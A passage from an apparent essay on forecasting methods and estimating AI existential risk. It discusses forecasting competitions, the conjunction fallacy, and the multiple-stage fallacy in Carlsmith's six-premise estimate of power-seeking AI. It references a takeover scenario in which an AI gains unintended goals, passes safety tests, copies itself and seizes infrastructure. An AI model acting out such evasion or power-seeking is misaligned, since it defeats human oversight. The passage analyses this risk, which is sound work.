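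In Green and Armstrong's re-analysis of the first competition, which covered 1,001 data series, the two simplest suitable methods had errors 34% smaller on average than those of the more complex methods. The difference was 27% in the second competition and only about 1% in the third. Green and Armstrong suggest that it shrank because entrants had learned how hard simple methods were to beat and had started using them.

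INSEAD's *Decision makers should rely on hybrid forecasting models* reports that sophisticated methods did gain a significant edge in the fourth competition, which had 100,000 series. But all six purely machine-learning entries did worse than a combination of three simple methods, according to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020).

Machine learning won the fifth M competition, M5. Entrants had to predict 28 days of Walmart's sales for 42,840 series, ranging from single products in single stores to larger totals (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, *The M5 Accuracy competition*, 2020). They had more than five years of daily records, along with prices, promotions and special events. According to the notes in *M5 Competition Virtual Awards Ceremony* (2020), the best entry was 22.4% more accurate than the best statistical benchmark, and the top 50 all used LightGBM,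 a program that combines many small decision trees. *Fathoming empirical forecasting competitions' winners* (Alroomi, Karamatzanis and colleagues, 2022) says that this result challenges the field's main lesson of the previous four decades, to keep methods "sophisticatedly simple", but also that it was the first of its kind.

Most of the complex entries did not do nearly so well. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, Kolassa (2021) reports that only 7.5% of teams beat exponential smoothing, a one-line formula, and that even the winner beat it on only 58.5% of the series. He suspects that Walmart's steady prices made the sales unusually easy for a simple method to predict, and says that some teams may have lost interest after a first attempt. Still, someone who had picked a team at random would probably have done worse than someone who used exponential smoothing. Entrants could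 find out which complex methods were better by testing them on 28 days of sales before the final round, but no such test is possible for existential catastrophes.

The sixth competition covered 100 financial assets, and *The M6 forecasting competition* (2023) stresses how hard entrants found it to beat the market consistently. More computing doesn't help much when past data contain little usable information about the future.

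### How a false model can win

A simple model can predict better than a complex one even when the simple model is known to be wrong. Suppose a bakery opens six days a week. Its true average is 22 loaves on three of those days and 18 on the other three, and random variation typically moves a day's sales by 6 loaves (the standard deviation). One forecaster uses a single average for every day, and another works out a separate average for each day of the week. Leaving aside the random variation that neither can predict, their expected squared errors after n weeks of records are:

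- one average: 4 + 6/n
- six averages: 36/n

A single average is always off by 2 loaves, however long the records, and the 4 is the square of that error. Statisticians call this part of the error bias. The other terms, called variance, come from noise in the records. They are larger for the second forecaster, who has only a sixth as much data for each average. After four weeks, the single average has an error of 5.5, compared with 9 for the second forecaster. The second forecaster becomes more accurate between the seventh and eighth weeks, and after fifty weeks has an error of 0.72, compared with 4.12 for the single average.

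Sales always depended on the day of the week. The single average predicted better at first because four weeks of records were too few to measure the differences between days reliably, so its early success wasn't evidence that sales were the same every day. Akaike's correction addresses the same problem by penalizing a model for each adjustable quantity.

Published results fit this pattern fairly well. Green and Armstrong describe a study that forecast television audiences from 34 past observations. A model using one cause had errors 37% smaller than two models using more. Complex methods did much better in the M5 competition, probably in part because entrants had thousands of related series and a program could learn from all of them at once.

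Dubova and colleagues argue that the case for simple models is weaker than this trade-off suggests. Simplifying a model helps when the simplifying assumption is right. If most new drugs don't work, it is reasonable to start by assuming that an untested drug has no effect, but it is much less reasonable to assume that aspirin has no side effects, because we already know it acts on the body in several ways.

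Dubova and colleagues also describe an exception to the usual account of overfitting, called double descent. As a model gains adjustable quantities, its errors on new data may rise and then fall again. In their illustration, the points come from a cubic curve, which has four adjustable quantities, with some noise added. A cubic and a polynomial with about a thousand adjustable quantities both predict well, but a polynomial with about twenty does not. This may be because a great many curves pass through the points when there are a thousand quantities, and the fitting procedure tends to produce a smooth one. Simplicity might then still be helping, but through the procedure rather than the number of quantities. They say it remains an open question how well such models work in entirely new settings.

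Part of the disagreement is about what counts as simple. Both sides would recommend averaging forecasts, which Green and Armstrong regard as inherently simple. But climate scientists average dozens of climate models, and Dubova and colleagues present this as a success for complexity.

Dubova and colleagues also distinguish two properties that people often confuse: having few components, such as causes, and being able to fit few possible outcomes. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of how light and matter interact, has many components but makes extremely precise predictions. "A misaligned AI will take control somehow" has one component but is compatible with almost any course of events. The second property is the one that protects against overfitting, so a scenario isn't protected just because it names only one cause.

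### Scoring forecasts about AI

Outside AI, simple projections have a good record against expert judgement. In *Decision making and planning under low levels of predictability*, Wright and Goodwin describe Philip Tetlock's study of about 28,000 political and economic predictions by about 280 experts. The experts usually did no better than simple statistical models. Enough AI forecasts can now be checked against outcomes to ask whether the same is true of them.

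Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with events. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events, were among those who underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* scored forecasts from a separate survey of 421 people, most of whom already expected rapid progress. The table combines results from both. FrontierMath consists of very hard mathematics problems, Cybench of cybersecurity contest tasks, and SWE-bench Verified of real software faults to fix.

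| Quantity | Forecaster | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath, end of 2025 | Survey median | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | Survey median | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, end of 2025 | Survey median | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | Survey median | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September |
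| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Respondents would probably have predicted Cybench scores better by simply extending the trend. Epoch AI read the few dozen explanations they gave and concluded that the forecasts missed partly because respondents talked about how hard the test was instead of projecting its scores. Many respondents did extend the trend for revenue, assuming it would double or triple each year, but it grew about 4.8 times. Even with an up-to-date starting figure, tripling would have given only $19.2 billion.

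Todd had also estimated what a "continuation of trend" would imply, and those numbers were too low as well. Progress had sped up in 2024, and it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster pace would last, so many of his forecasts fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't fully appreciate that on a logarithmic curve, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%.

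There are several ways to extend a trend. Suppose a test score rises from 10% to 20% in a year. A straight line puts it at 50% three years after that. An S-shaped curve, on which the odds of a correct answer grow by the same factor each year, puts it at 74%. Repeated doubling gives 160%, which is impossible. All three rules are short, have two adjustable quantities, and fit both data points exactly, so choosing between them takes judgement about how the test works.

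There is one fairly direct comparison between a straight-line forecast and human guesses. ForecastBench measures how well AI systems predict real events and compares their predictions with those superforecasters made in 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* extends a straight line through past scores and projects that AI systems will match superforecasters in late 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028. The institute also recorded guesses from the statistician Nate Silver, who expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen, who expected one or two. In a larger survey described in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

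The line predicted well. In 2026 the institute announced the result in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, but warned that the human scores it relied on were ageing. A fresh comparison in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found ten professional forecasters ahead of the best ten AI systems by a margin far too small to be statistically significant. Cowen's guess was also about right, so some judgement did well, and this is only one question.

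Todd's scoring is weaker evidence about methods, because it compares groups of people, most of whom probably mixed projection with judgement. The misses are also related. If AI progress speeds up, forecasts of test scores and revenue will all be too low, so ten misses may amount to little more than one mistake. A speed-up also makes the forecasts of fastest growth the most accurate. Eighteen months of faster progress show that many people were too conservative about this period, but not that the most aggressive forecasts will continue to be the most accurate. Forecasts also didn't have to be simple to be accurate, since Todd ranks the very detailed *AI 2027* among the most accurate.

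### Where there is no series to extend

Some of the largest errors concerned events with no earlier instances to project from. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. The median answer was about 2054, but OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of the prize problems in September 2026. Todd had put the chance of such a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. AI had solved none of the Millennium problems before that September, so the simplest projection was that it would continue to solve none. AI has also caused no existential catastrophes so far, so the same method would project none.

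Wright and Goodwin explain why unique events are hard to forecast well. Weather forecasters can learn to give good probabilities because they make many similar predictions and soon see the results. A unique event has no comparable past cases, so nobody can check whether the probabilities people give for it are reliable.

Green and Armstrong are more hopeful that simple methods can help with unusual events, for which they say these methods seem well suited. For example, asking experts for analogies helped to predict how many people would take up two new government programmes. In another study, volunteers played the people involved in eight real conflicts, and their forecasts of the decisions had errors 47% smaller than those of experts in game theory, the mathematics of strategic choice. These results are impressive for situations that look one of a kind, but the researchers could score the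 methods across all eight conflicts because they knew how each had ended, which nobody can yet do for AI takeovers.

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) writes that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, but that we still need to learn how much their performance drops on other kinds. His first example is conditional questions, and Breakout is a chain of them. If a system acquires an unintended goal, will it pass the safety tests? If it passes them, will it copy itself elsewhere?

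The simple methods that did well in the competitions also include little information about causes. Exponential smoothing can forecast bread sales accurately without weather data, but that doesn't show that the weather has no effect on how much bread people buy. Sober calls leaving out a cause without denying it the razor of silence. Predicting that commercial competition alone will cause people to lose control uses the razor of denial, because it rules out other causes. The M competitions never tested a claim of that kind.

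## How much should each added detail lower a scenario's probability?

Adding a detail never makes a scenario more probable, but some details cost far more than others. By the chain rule, for a scenario S and a detail D:

P(S and D) = P(S) × P(D given S)

The second factor determines what the detail costs. If D is nearly certain given the rest of the story, the factor is close to 1 and the detail costs almost nothing. Take the short version of Breakout, with its invented probability of 0.05, and add one detail at a time, again with invented numbers:

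| Added detail | Probability given the rest | Breakout with the detail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People try to switch the system off | 0.98 | 0.049 |
| The developer is an American company | 0.7 | 0.035 |
| The seizure happens at a weekend | 0.29 | 0.014 |
| The seizure happens in March 2031 | 0.01 | 0.0005 |

With all four details, the probability is about 1 in 10,000, assuming that each detail stays as probable when the others are true. This is no reason to worry less about Breakout, because its total probability is still 500 in 10,000. The other 499 come from versions in which at least one of these details is different.

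A detail's probability given the rest of the story can be very different from its probability on its own. An emergency meeting of the UN Security Council about a runaway AI system is improbable in any particular week, but adding one to a story in which such a system has just seized a country's power grid would lower the story's probability only a little. Adding that the country's street lights still work might lower it a lot, even though working street lights are almost certain in an ordinary week.

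### Linda, Reagan and Poland

People often judge a prediction more probable with a detail than without it, an error known as the conjunction fallacy. In *Judgments Of and By Representativeness*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked 93 people to rank four possible events of 1981 by probability. One was that President Reagan would provide federal support for unwed mothers, and another was that he would do so and also cut federal support to local governments. 68% ranked the combination above the support alone.

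Some of them may have thought that Reagan would support unwed mothers only in a deal that gave him the cuts. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify the ranking. Even if that were certain, the probability of the cuts given the support would be 1, so the two predictions would be equally probable.

The most famous example is about Linda, whom Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* as a bright, outspoken 31-year-old philosophy graduate who, as a student, had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second answer was chosen by 85% of them, but it can't be right because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

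People with relevant training also made the error. Doctoral students in decision science made it as often as undergraduates when ranking eight statements about Linda. On a simpler form of the question, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses got it wrong. Physicians ranking a patient's possible symptoms made the same kind of error in 91% of cases.

The experiment closest to forecasting AI catastrophes took place in July 1982 at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. The 115 participants were mostly professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and that suspension. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

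Tversky and Kahneman found the same pattern with two other predictions for 1983:

| Outcome alone | Average | Outcome with a cause | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | A Californian earthquake causes a flood that drowns over 1,000 | 3.1% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically and US consumption falls 30% | 0.36% |

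### Why the detail helps

Tversky and Kahneman think people make this mistake because they judge probability by representativeness, or how well an outcome fits their picture of the person or process behind it. Linda doesn't seem like a bank teller, but she does seem like a feminist, so adding feminism improves the fit. When the researchers described her only as "a 31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked the statements correctly.

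A plausible causal link can also make people think two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is alone. In one study, 58% of students thought a man picked at random from a health survey was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question combined one man's heart attack with an unrelated man's age, the error rate fell to 29%. The link between age and heart attacks seems to have produced about half of the errors. This result is more worrying for forecasters than the Linda result because scenarios usually consist of causes and effects.

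Critics have suggested that people interpret the question differently than the experimenter intended. If they take "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, the popular answer may be correct. This probably accounts for some of the errors. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the first statement to say that Linda was a bank teller "whether or not" she was a feminist, the error rate was 57%. But 60 of 62 physicians said they had not taken a listed symptom to be the patient's only one. The Istanbul forecasters are also unlikely to have made this kind of interpretation. As the essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out, each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken "suspension" to mean "suspension but no invasion" by contrast with the other.

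People may instead be ranking statements by how informative they are. A forecast of 6% to 9% inflation is less probable than one of 3% to 12%, but it may be more useful. Tversky and Kahneman accept that this is a sensible way to choose what to say, but they don't think it explains the errors, because people also make them when betting. In one experiment, students could win $25 if their chosen sequence appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. Of those who played for real money, 65% chose green-red-green-red-red-red over red-green-red-red-red. The shorter sequence is the longer one without its first green, so it wins whenever the longer one does.

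People may also confuse the probability that two events both happen with the probability of one given the other. A break in relations is quite probable given an invasion, and a forecaster may let that number influence the estimate that both will happen. Tversky and Kahneman think this happens, though people don't simply answer the conditional question instead. In another version of the heart attack problem, students who made the conjunction error estimated on average that 45% of men were over 55 and had had a heart attack, while students asked for the rate of heart attacks among men over 55 answered 59%.

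### When a detail is a reminder

A more charitable explanation of the Polish example is that the forecasters who read only about a suspension may not have thought of an invasion. Suppose one of them considered only ordinary diplomatic quarrels and answered 0.1%. A colleague in the other group read about an invasion of Poland, gave it a 1% chance, gave a break in relations a 40% chance if Poland were invaded, and answered 0.4%. Neither contradicted themselves, but the first forecaster overlooked a way for the break to happen, and on hearing of it should raise the estimate for a suspension to about 0.5%.

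Tversky and Kahneman describe the Californian earthquake as a reminder of a possible cause. They suggest that the effect was smaller for oil because a large fall in consumption already makes people think of a price rise. But forgotten causes can't explain the Linda result, because the students saw both statements together.

So the experiment shows that at least one of the two averages was wrong, without showing which. If the detail misled people, the estimate for the invasion and suspension was too high. If it reminded them of something, the estimate for the suspension alone was too low. Someone who reads Breakout and becomes more worried about AI takeover may be making either adjustment. It can be perfectly reasonable to become more worried, as long as they still think a takeover of any kind at least as probable as Breakout. (A related tendency, the unpacking effect, is to give an event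 a higher probability once its possible forms are listed.)

### Replications

How often people make the error depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. When students estimated percentages in the heart attack problem, 65% made the error. The rate fell to 25% when Tversky and Kahneman asked how many of 100 men had each characteristic, and to 11% when students also had to estimate how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman warn that they designed their problems to produce errors, so these rates don't show how common the fallacy is in everyday life.

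Ralph Hertwig, a psychologist, suspected that people misread the word "and". "Bank tellers and feminists" might mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does on an invitation. He and Kahneman tested this together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and published mixed results in 2001. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated the study with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Each person saw one version of a question. On average, people estimated that 9.9 of 100 people like Linda were bank tellers, and that 18.8 were bank tellers and feminists. The average was 19.6 with the less ambiguous wording "bank tellers and are feminists", so misreading "and" doesn't seem to explain the higher estimate. But the effect did not appear for James, a dropout from a bohemian family, for whom the averages were 18.4 for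 Republicans and 15.2 for Republicans and artists.

In *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, Charness, Karni and Levin found that people committed the fallacy significantly less often than in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments when offered small rewards, and far less often when they could consult one or two others. They doubt that the fallacy matters much for real economic decisions. It may matter more for forecasts of human extinction, since nobody could collect a reward for correctly predicting it. In *Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making*, Marshall and Meins (2026) found that thinking aloud reduced adults' errors about people's characteristics, but not their errors in a game with known odds.

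The original result has therefore been replicated, though it is less universal than the 85% figure suggests. The replications used descriptions of people and games of chance, so they are only indirect evidence about forecasts like the one in Istanbul.

### The same pattern in estimates of AI risk

A survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), contains a similar inconsistency. Some respondents estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5%. Others estimated the probability that humans' inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10%. The second question excludes some causes that the first includes, such as deliberate misuse, so its answer should not be higher.

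AI Impacts suggests that noise or the representativeness heuristic could explain the result. Grace (2022), one of the organisers, calls it weird but notes that different people answered the two questions and that the median was close to the divide between 5% and 10%. People like round numbers, so a small difference in opinion could move a median from one figure to the other.

Noise became a less convincing explanation a year later, when a survey drew much larger groups. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the same medians, from 1,321 answers to the broad question and 661 to the narrow one. The means were 16.2% and 19.4%. Based on the published spread of answers, chance would produce a gap that large between the means less than 1% of the time if the two groups held the same views. For the 2022 gap, the probability is about 8%.

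The means also show a smaller inconsistency than the medians do, about a fifth rather than a factor of two. As with Poland, we can't tell from the inconsistency whether "inability to control" makes the risk sound too probable or reminds researchers of a cause they would otherwise have missed.

### "Burdensome Details"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for his warnings about AI, drew practical advice from these experiments in the essay *Burdensome Details*. He wants people who think about the future to treat every detail as a burden, be wary of the word "and", and ask of each claim, "How do we know this detail?" One of his examples is a story about nanotechnological war in which China refuses to follow an arms control agreement. The question there is how the storyteller knows it will be China, and a reader could ask the same about the Chinese theft in *AI 2027*.

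Yudkowsky also recommends adding "absurdities" rather than averaging them. He measures absurdity in bits, where each bit halves the probability. If Reagan's support for unwed mothers has an absurdity of 4 bits (1 in 16) and the cuts have 1 bit (1 in 2), the combination has 5 bits (1 in 32). People who average the two let the plausible cuts offset the implausible support. Strictly, the absurdity of the cuts should be measured on the assumption that Reagan provides the support. If he would support unwed mothers only in exchange for cuts, the cuts add no bits and the total stays at 4.

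His suggestion that the Istanbul forecasters should have reduced their estimate by "a factor of four, at least" is harder to defend as general advice. The two averages differed by a factor of about 3.4 (0.47 / 0.14), so if the whole error lay in the higher number, dividing it by 3.4 would be the smallest correction that made them consistent. If half the probability of a suspension came from causes other than an invasion, the higher number would have to be divided by nearly seven. If the error lay in the lower number, no reduction would be needed. A fixed penalty for each added detail would also be too large for details that barely lower a scenario's probability, such as people trying to switch off a system that is attacking them.

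Asking how we know each detail avoids this problem, because the reader has to estimate P(D given S) case by case. It also helps keep evidence for one claim from making a whole story seem well supported. Yudkowsky once met someone captivated by the theory that universes replicate through black holes made by advanced civilisations. Evidence that universes replicate wouldn't show that they do so through black holes, or that civilisations make those black holes. Likewise, proof that AI systems acquire unintended goals would raise the first factor in the short Breakout from 0.5 to 1. If the later factors stayed the same, the scenario's probability would rise only from 0.05 to 0.10, because the system would still have to copy itself and seize the infrastructure.

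### Stories that don't contain each other

People often misuse the conjunction rule by calling the scenario with fewer claims more probable. The rule can rank two scenarios only when one includes all the claims of the other, so it can't rank Breakout and Drift.

Suppose someone predicts that a baker will sell the shop this year and that the buyer will turn it into a café. If the sale has a probability of 0.3, and the café has a probability of 0.5 given a sale, the two claims together have a probability of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Someone else predicts that tomorrow the baker will arrive before six, open on time, sell a loaf in the first ten minutes, run out of rolls by noon, close at five and open again the next day. If each of these six claims has a probability of 0.9 given those before it, together they have a probability of 0.9⁶, or about 0.53.

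The six-claim story is three and a half times as probable as the two-claim story. It would need about eighteen claims like its current six to become as improbable as the two-claim story. A few surprising claims can lower a scenario's probability more than many ordinary ones.

Yudkowsky says that the players in the die example should have thought, "Sequence 1 is short! I should go with Sequence 1!" That works because the longer sequence contains the shorter one, but the lesson is easy to overextend. Three reds in a row have a probability of 1/27, or about 0.04, on any three given rolls, while four greens in a row have a probability of 16/81, or about 0.20, on any four. The longer sequence is more probable here because each roll is more likely to be green than red.

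Two scenarios that share a core are easier to compare. If S is an AI takeover, D says that the system uses a biological weapon and E says that it uses drones, then:

P(S and D) / P(S and E) = P(D given S) / P(E given S)

When we compare methods of takeover, the probability of a takeover cancels out, so people who disagree about how likely one is can still agree on which method it would probably involve. This doesn't help much in comparing Breakout and Drift, because they share too little.

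### What a vague scenario leaves out

A scenario's description can be vague because it leaves something open or because it omits something the scenario requires. "AI takes control from humans" leaves the year open, which makes it more probable than a version with a date. It also omits that attempts to stop the AI fail, but the AI can't take control unless they do. Adding that detail doesn't lower the scenario's probability, because the detail's probability given the rest is 1.

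To tell whether a detail lowers a scenario's probability, we can ask whether the scenario could still happen if the detail were false. An AI takeover could happen without the theft in *AI 2027*, so including the theft lowers the scenario's probability. A takeover couldn't happen without a system capable of it, so spelling out that requirement adds no assumption and doesn't lower the probability.

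Suppose a reader gives a probability of 0.3 to the claim that people will permanently lose control to AI by 2050. Someone then points out that this requires three things. AI systems must become capable enough to run the main institutions, which the reader gives 0.6. People must hand those institutions over, which gets 0.5 if the systems are capable. And people must be unable to take them back, which gets 0.4 if the handover happens. The product is 0.12. The original claim already depended on all three requirements, so spelling them out doesn't make the scenario less probable, and the reader has given two inconsistent estimates of it.

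The conjunction rule doesn't determine which estimate to change. The 0.3 may have been too high because the short description left out the difficulties, or the three later numbers may be too low, an error Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Either way, a critic who counts claims will penalise an author who states the requirements more than one who leaves them implicit.

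## When does multiplying the steps understate the risk?

Several published estimates of AI risk come from multiplying the probabilities of steps in this way. Critics say the method can make almost anything look improbable, including events that later happen.

### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems will permanently take power from humans by 2070. He divided the scenario into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true.

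| Premise | Estimate | Product so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as science or strategy, make plans, and understand what power would let them do | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
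| 4. Some systems in use do seek power in unintended ways, causing over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| 5. This grows until almost all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith was unsure of his final 5% estimate. His central estimate moved between about 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what he had been thinking about. Using high-end numbers for every premise gave about 40%. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10%, but he didn't give new figures for the premises.

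Small changes to the estimates can roughly double the result. Raising the first five to 75%, 92%, 46%, 75% and 46% gives 10.4%. Being nearly certain of the first two premises has about the same effect, since the other four multiply to 9.9%.

Carlsmith calls his 5% estimate a lower bound, because a catastrophe of this kind could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. But 5% is a lower bound only if his estimates for the six premises are right. If 40% is much too high for the third premise, the true risk could be below 5%.

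He also says the method could mislead him, because it is hard to imagine really having learned that the earlier premises are true. People may also be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, so each extra premise pushes the total down. As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The agreement with the longer version offers limited reassurance, because he already knew that version's answer, and he says the exercise doesn't do much to remove the bias.

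### Trump's six stages

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't estimate probabilities this way at all. He named the multiple-stage fallacy in a March 2016 Facebook post that criticised a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver had listed six stages that Donald Trump would need to get through to win the Republican presidential nomination, from an early "free-for-all" to an "endgame" at the party's convention. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each stage, which implies at most a 0.5⁶, or about 2%, chance of winning the nomination.

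By late March 2016, Trump had passed the first four stages. Multiplying Silver's estimates for the remaining two gave him a 25% chance of passing both (0.5 × 0.5), while prediction markets gave him 74%. Trump won the nomination, and Silver wrote that "we basically got the Republican race wrong", as Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* reported.

The gap between 25% and 74% is better evidence against Silver's reasoning than Trump's win is, because it concerns what Silver should have expected if Trump got that far. Events with a 2% chance sometimes happen, so the win doesn't show that 2% was a bad estimate in August. Yudkowsky accepts that a low number might have been reasonable then.

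Yudkowsky's main explanation is that Silver didn't properly condition the later stages on the earlier ones. When Silver estimated the last two stages, he was probably imagining the Trump of August 2015, whom he expected to fail, rather than the much stronger candidate Trump would be after winning four stages. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know they should condition on earlier stages find it hard to change their minds enough in response to events they have only imagined. The party's nomination rules also helped Trump. According to Princeton Election Consortium's *Did data journalism lose*, they had tilted the field towards him by January 2016, and his victory was close to inevitable by early February.

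Forecasters may also treat a stage as necessary when the outcome can happen without it. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument, points out that Trump won so many delegates in the fifth stage that the convention fight in the sixth never happened. Including an unnecessary stage with a probability of 50% wrongly halves the estimate.

Multiplying the steps can also understate the risk because people prefer moderate probabilities. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a post on LessWrong, gives the example of a proposition whose correct probability is 0.9. A sceptic divides it into 24 smaller claims, and a cautious reader gives each one 0.95. The product is 0.29. To reach 0.9, the reader would need to average about 0.996 per claim, and few people would feel comfortable giving 24 probabilities that high.

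A preference for moderate numbers can make the product too high as well as too low. If two steps have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the product is 0.09. Someone who moves both towards the middle, to 0.8 and 0.2, gets 0.16, which is too high. The preference understates the risk mainly when most of the steps are likely, so the criticism applies better to a list of near-certain steps than to Carlsmith's third and fifth premises, both at 40%.

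### When the steps share a cause

Conditioning matters because several steps may depend on the same unknown fact. Suppose a catastrophe has five steps, and we don't know whether governments and companies will respond well to warnings about AI. In half the possible worlds they respond badly and each step has a probability of 0.9, while in the other half they respond well and each step's probability is 0.1. Within each kind of world, the steps are independent.

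The average probability of each step is 0.5, so someone who multiplies the averages gets 0.5⁵, or about 3%. To get the right answer, we have to multiply within each kind of world first and average afterwards:

0.5 × 0.9⁵ + 0.5 × 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.295

The risk is about 30%, more than nine times the first answer. Nearly all of it comes from the worlds where people respond badly.

The chain rule gives the same result if we use the right conditional probabilities. The first step has a probability of 0.5. If it happens, the odds are nine to one that we are in a world where people respond badly, so the second step has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The next three have probabilities of about 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90. Suppose a forecaster conditions every estimate on the earlier steps but moves only half as far from 0.5 as the evidence justifies, and says 0.5, 0.66, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.70. The product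 is 11%, which misses almost two thirds of the risk.

Dependence between steps can also make a risk smaller than the product of their overall probabilities. Suppose the probability of a serious AI accident is 0.5. The probability that people later lose control of AI is 0.8 without an accident but only 0.2 after one, because the accident persuades governments to act. The overall probability of losing control is then 0.5. Multiplying the two overall probabilities gives 0.25 for an accident followed by a loss of control, but the correct probability is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

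Carlsmith's premises probably make each other more likely in some ways and less likely in others. He expects a good number of warning incidents before any system does $1 trillion of damage. If the fourth premise is true, people have responded inadequately to those warnings, which makes the fifth more likely. But $1 trillion is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and such a large loss would give governments and companies a strong reason to act. Carlsmith weighs both considerations in reaching 40% for the fifth premise. Someone who thinks he gave too little weight to the earlier failures should raise that number, but can still multiply the probabilities.

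### In defence of multiplying

Yudkowsky's most extreme example of the fallacy was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that a person frozen after death would later be revived. Kaufman replied in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016) that all his probabilities were conditional, as a footnote had explained. For instance, his probability that the cryonics company would fail assumed that society had not collapsed. He also said that he had left out alternative routes because only one seemed to have a serious chance, and that he had not been looking for reasons to be sceptical, since he had decided in advance to sign up if the number came out high enough.

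A commenter on Yudkowsky's post still saw a problem with Kaufman's figures, which implied only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen properly and stay frozen. If that did happen, one explanation would be that cryonics had become a large and successful industry, which would also make someone more likely to develop the technology for revival. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to consider such explanations for each of roughly 30 estimates. He accepts that this is hard, and that the difficulty is a reason to take the resulting predictions less seriously.

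Kaufman also observes that businesses successfully use the method to predict how many website visitors will buy something. Suppose 10,000 people visit a shop's website, 2,000 of them put something in the basket, 1,000 of those begin to pay, and 800 finish. The rates are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and their product is 0.08. The shop measures each rate among people who completed the earlier steps, so it observes the conditional probabilities directly. But nobody can look at a thousand worlds in which Carlsmith's first four premises came true and count how many ended in disempowerment. The method's success in business therefore supports the arithmetic, but it is little evidence of how well people can estimate the probabilities for AI risk.

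A reply to the LessWrong post jokingly describes a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the mistake of thinking that the chain rule is false. The chain rule is a theorem, so failed forecasts can't refute it. The errors come from treating optional stages as required and from giving estimates that don't reflect what forecasters would have learned by the time they reached each stage. If Yudkowsky is right that people often make these errors, that is a reason to check each product carefully, but it doesn't justify his recommendation to reject every product.

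Carlsmith answers that using fewer premises, or guessing the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to be true. Some events do have many requirements, and a forecaster who never separates them is open to the conjunction fallacy. Showing that one method is biased doesn't show that another is better. When a direct estimate differs from the product of the step probabilities, it makes sense to look for the step that accounts for the difference.

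### Bentham's Bulldog and Max Harms

The same dispute came up over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about superintelligent AI. A blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog reviewed it and listed five ways in which humanity might avoid the catastrophe:

- people never build such AI (10%)
- ordinary training makes it safe enough (70%)
- better alignment methods work (70%)
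- people see dangerous near misses and shut it down (60%)
- the AI is unable to defeat humanity (20%)

Each probability assumes that the earlier ways have failed. The risk is therefore 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8, or 2.6%.

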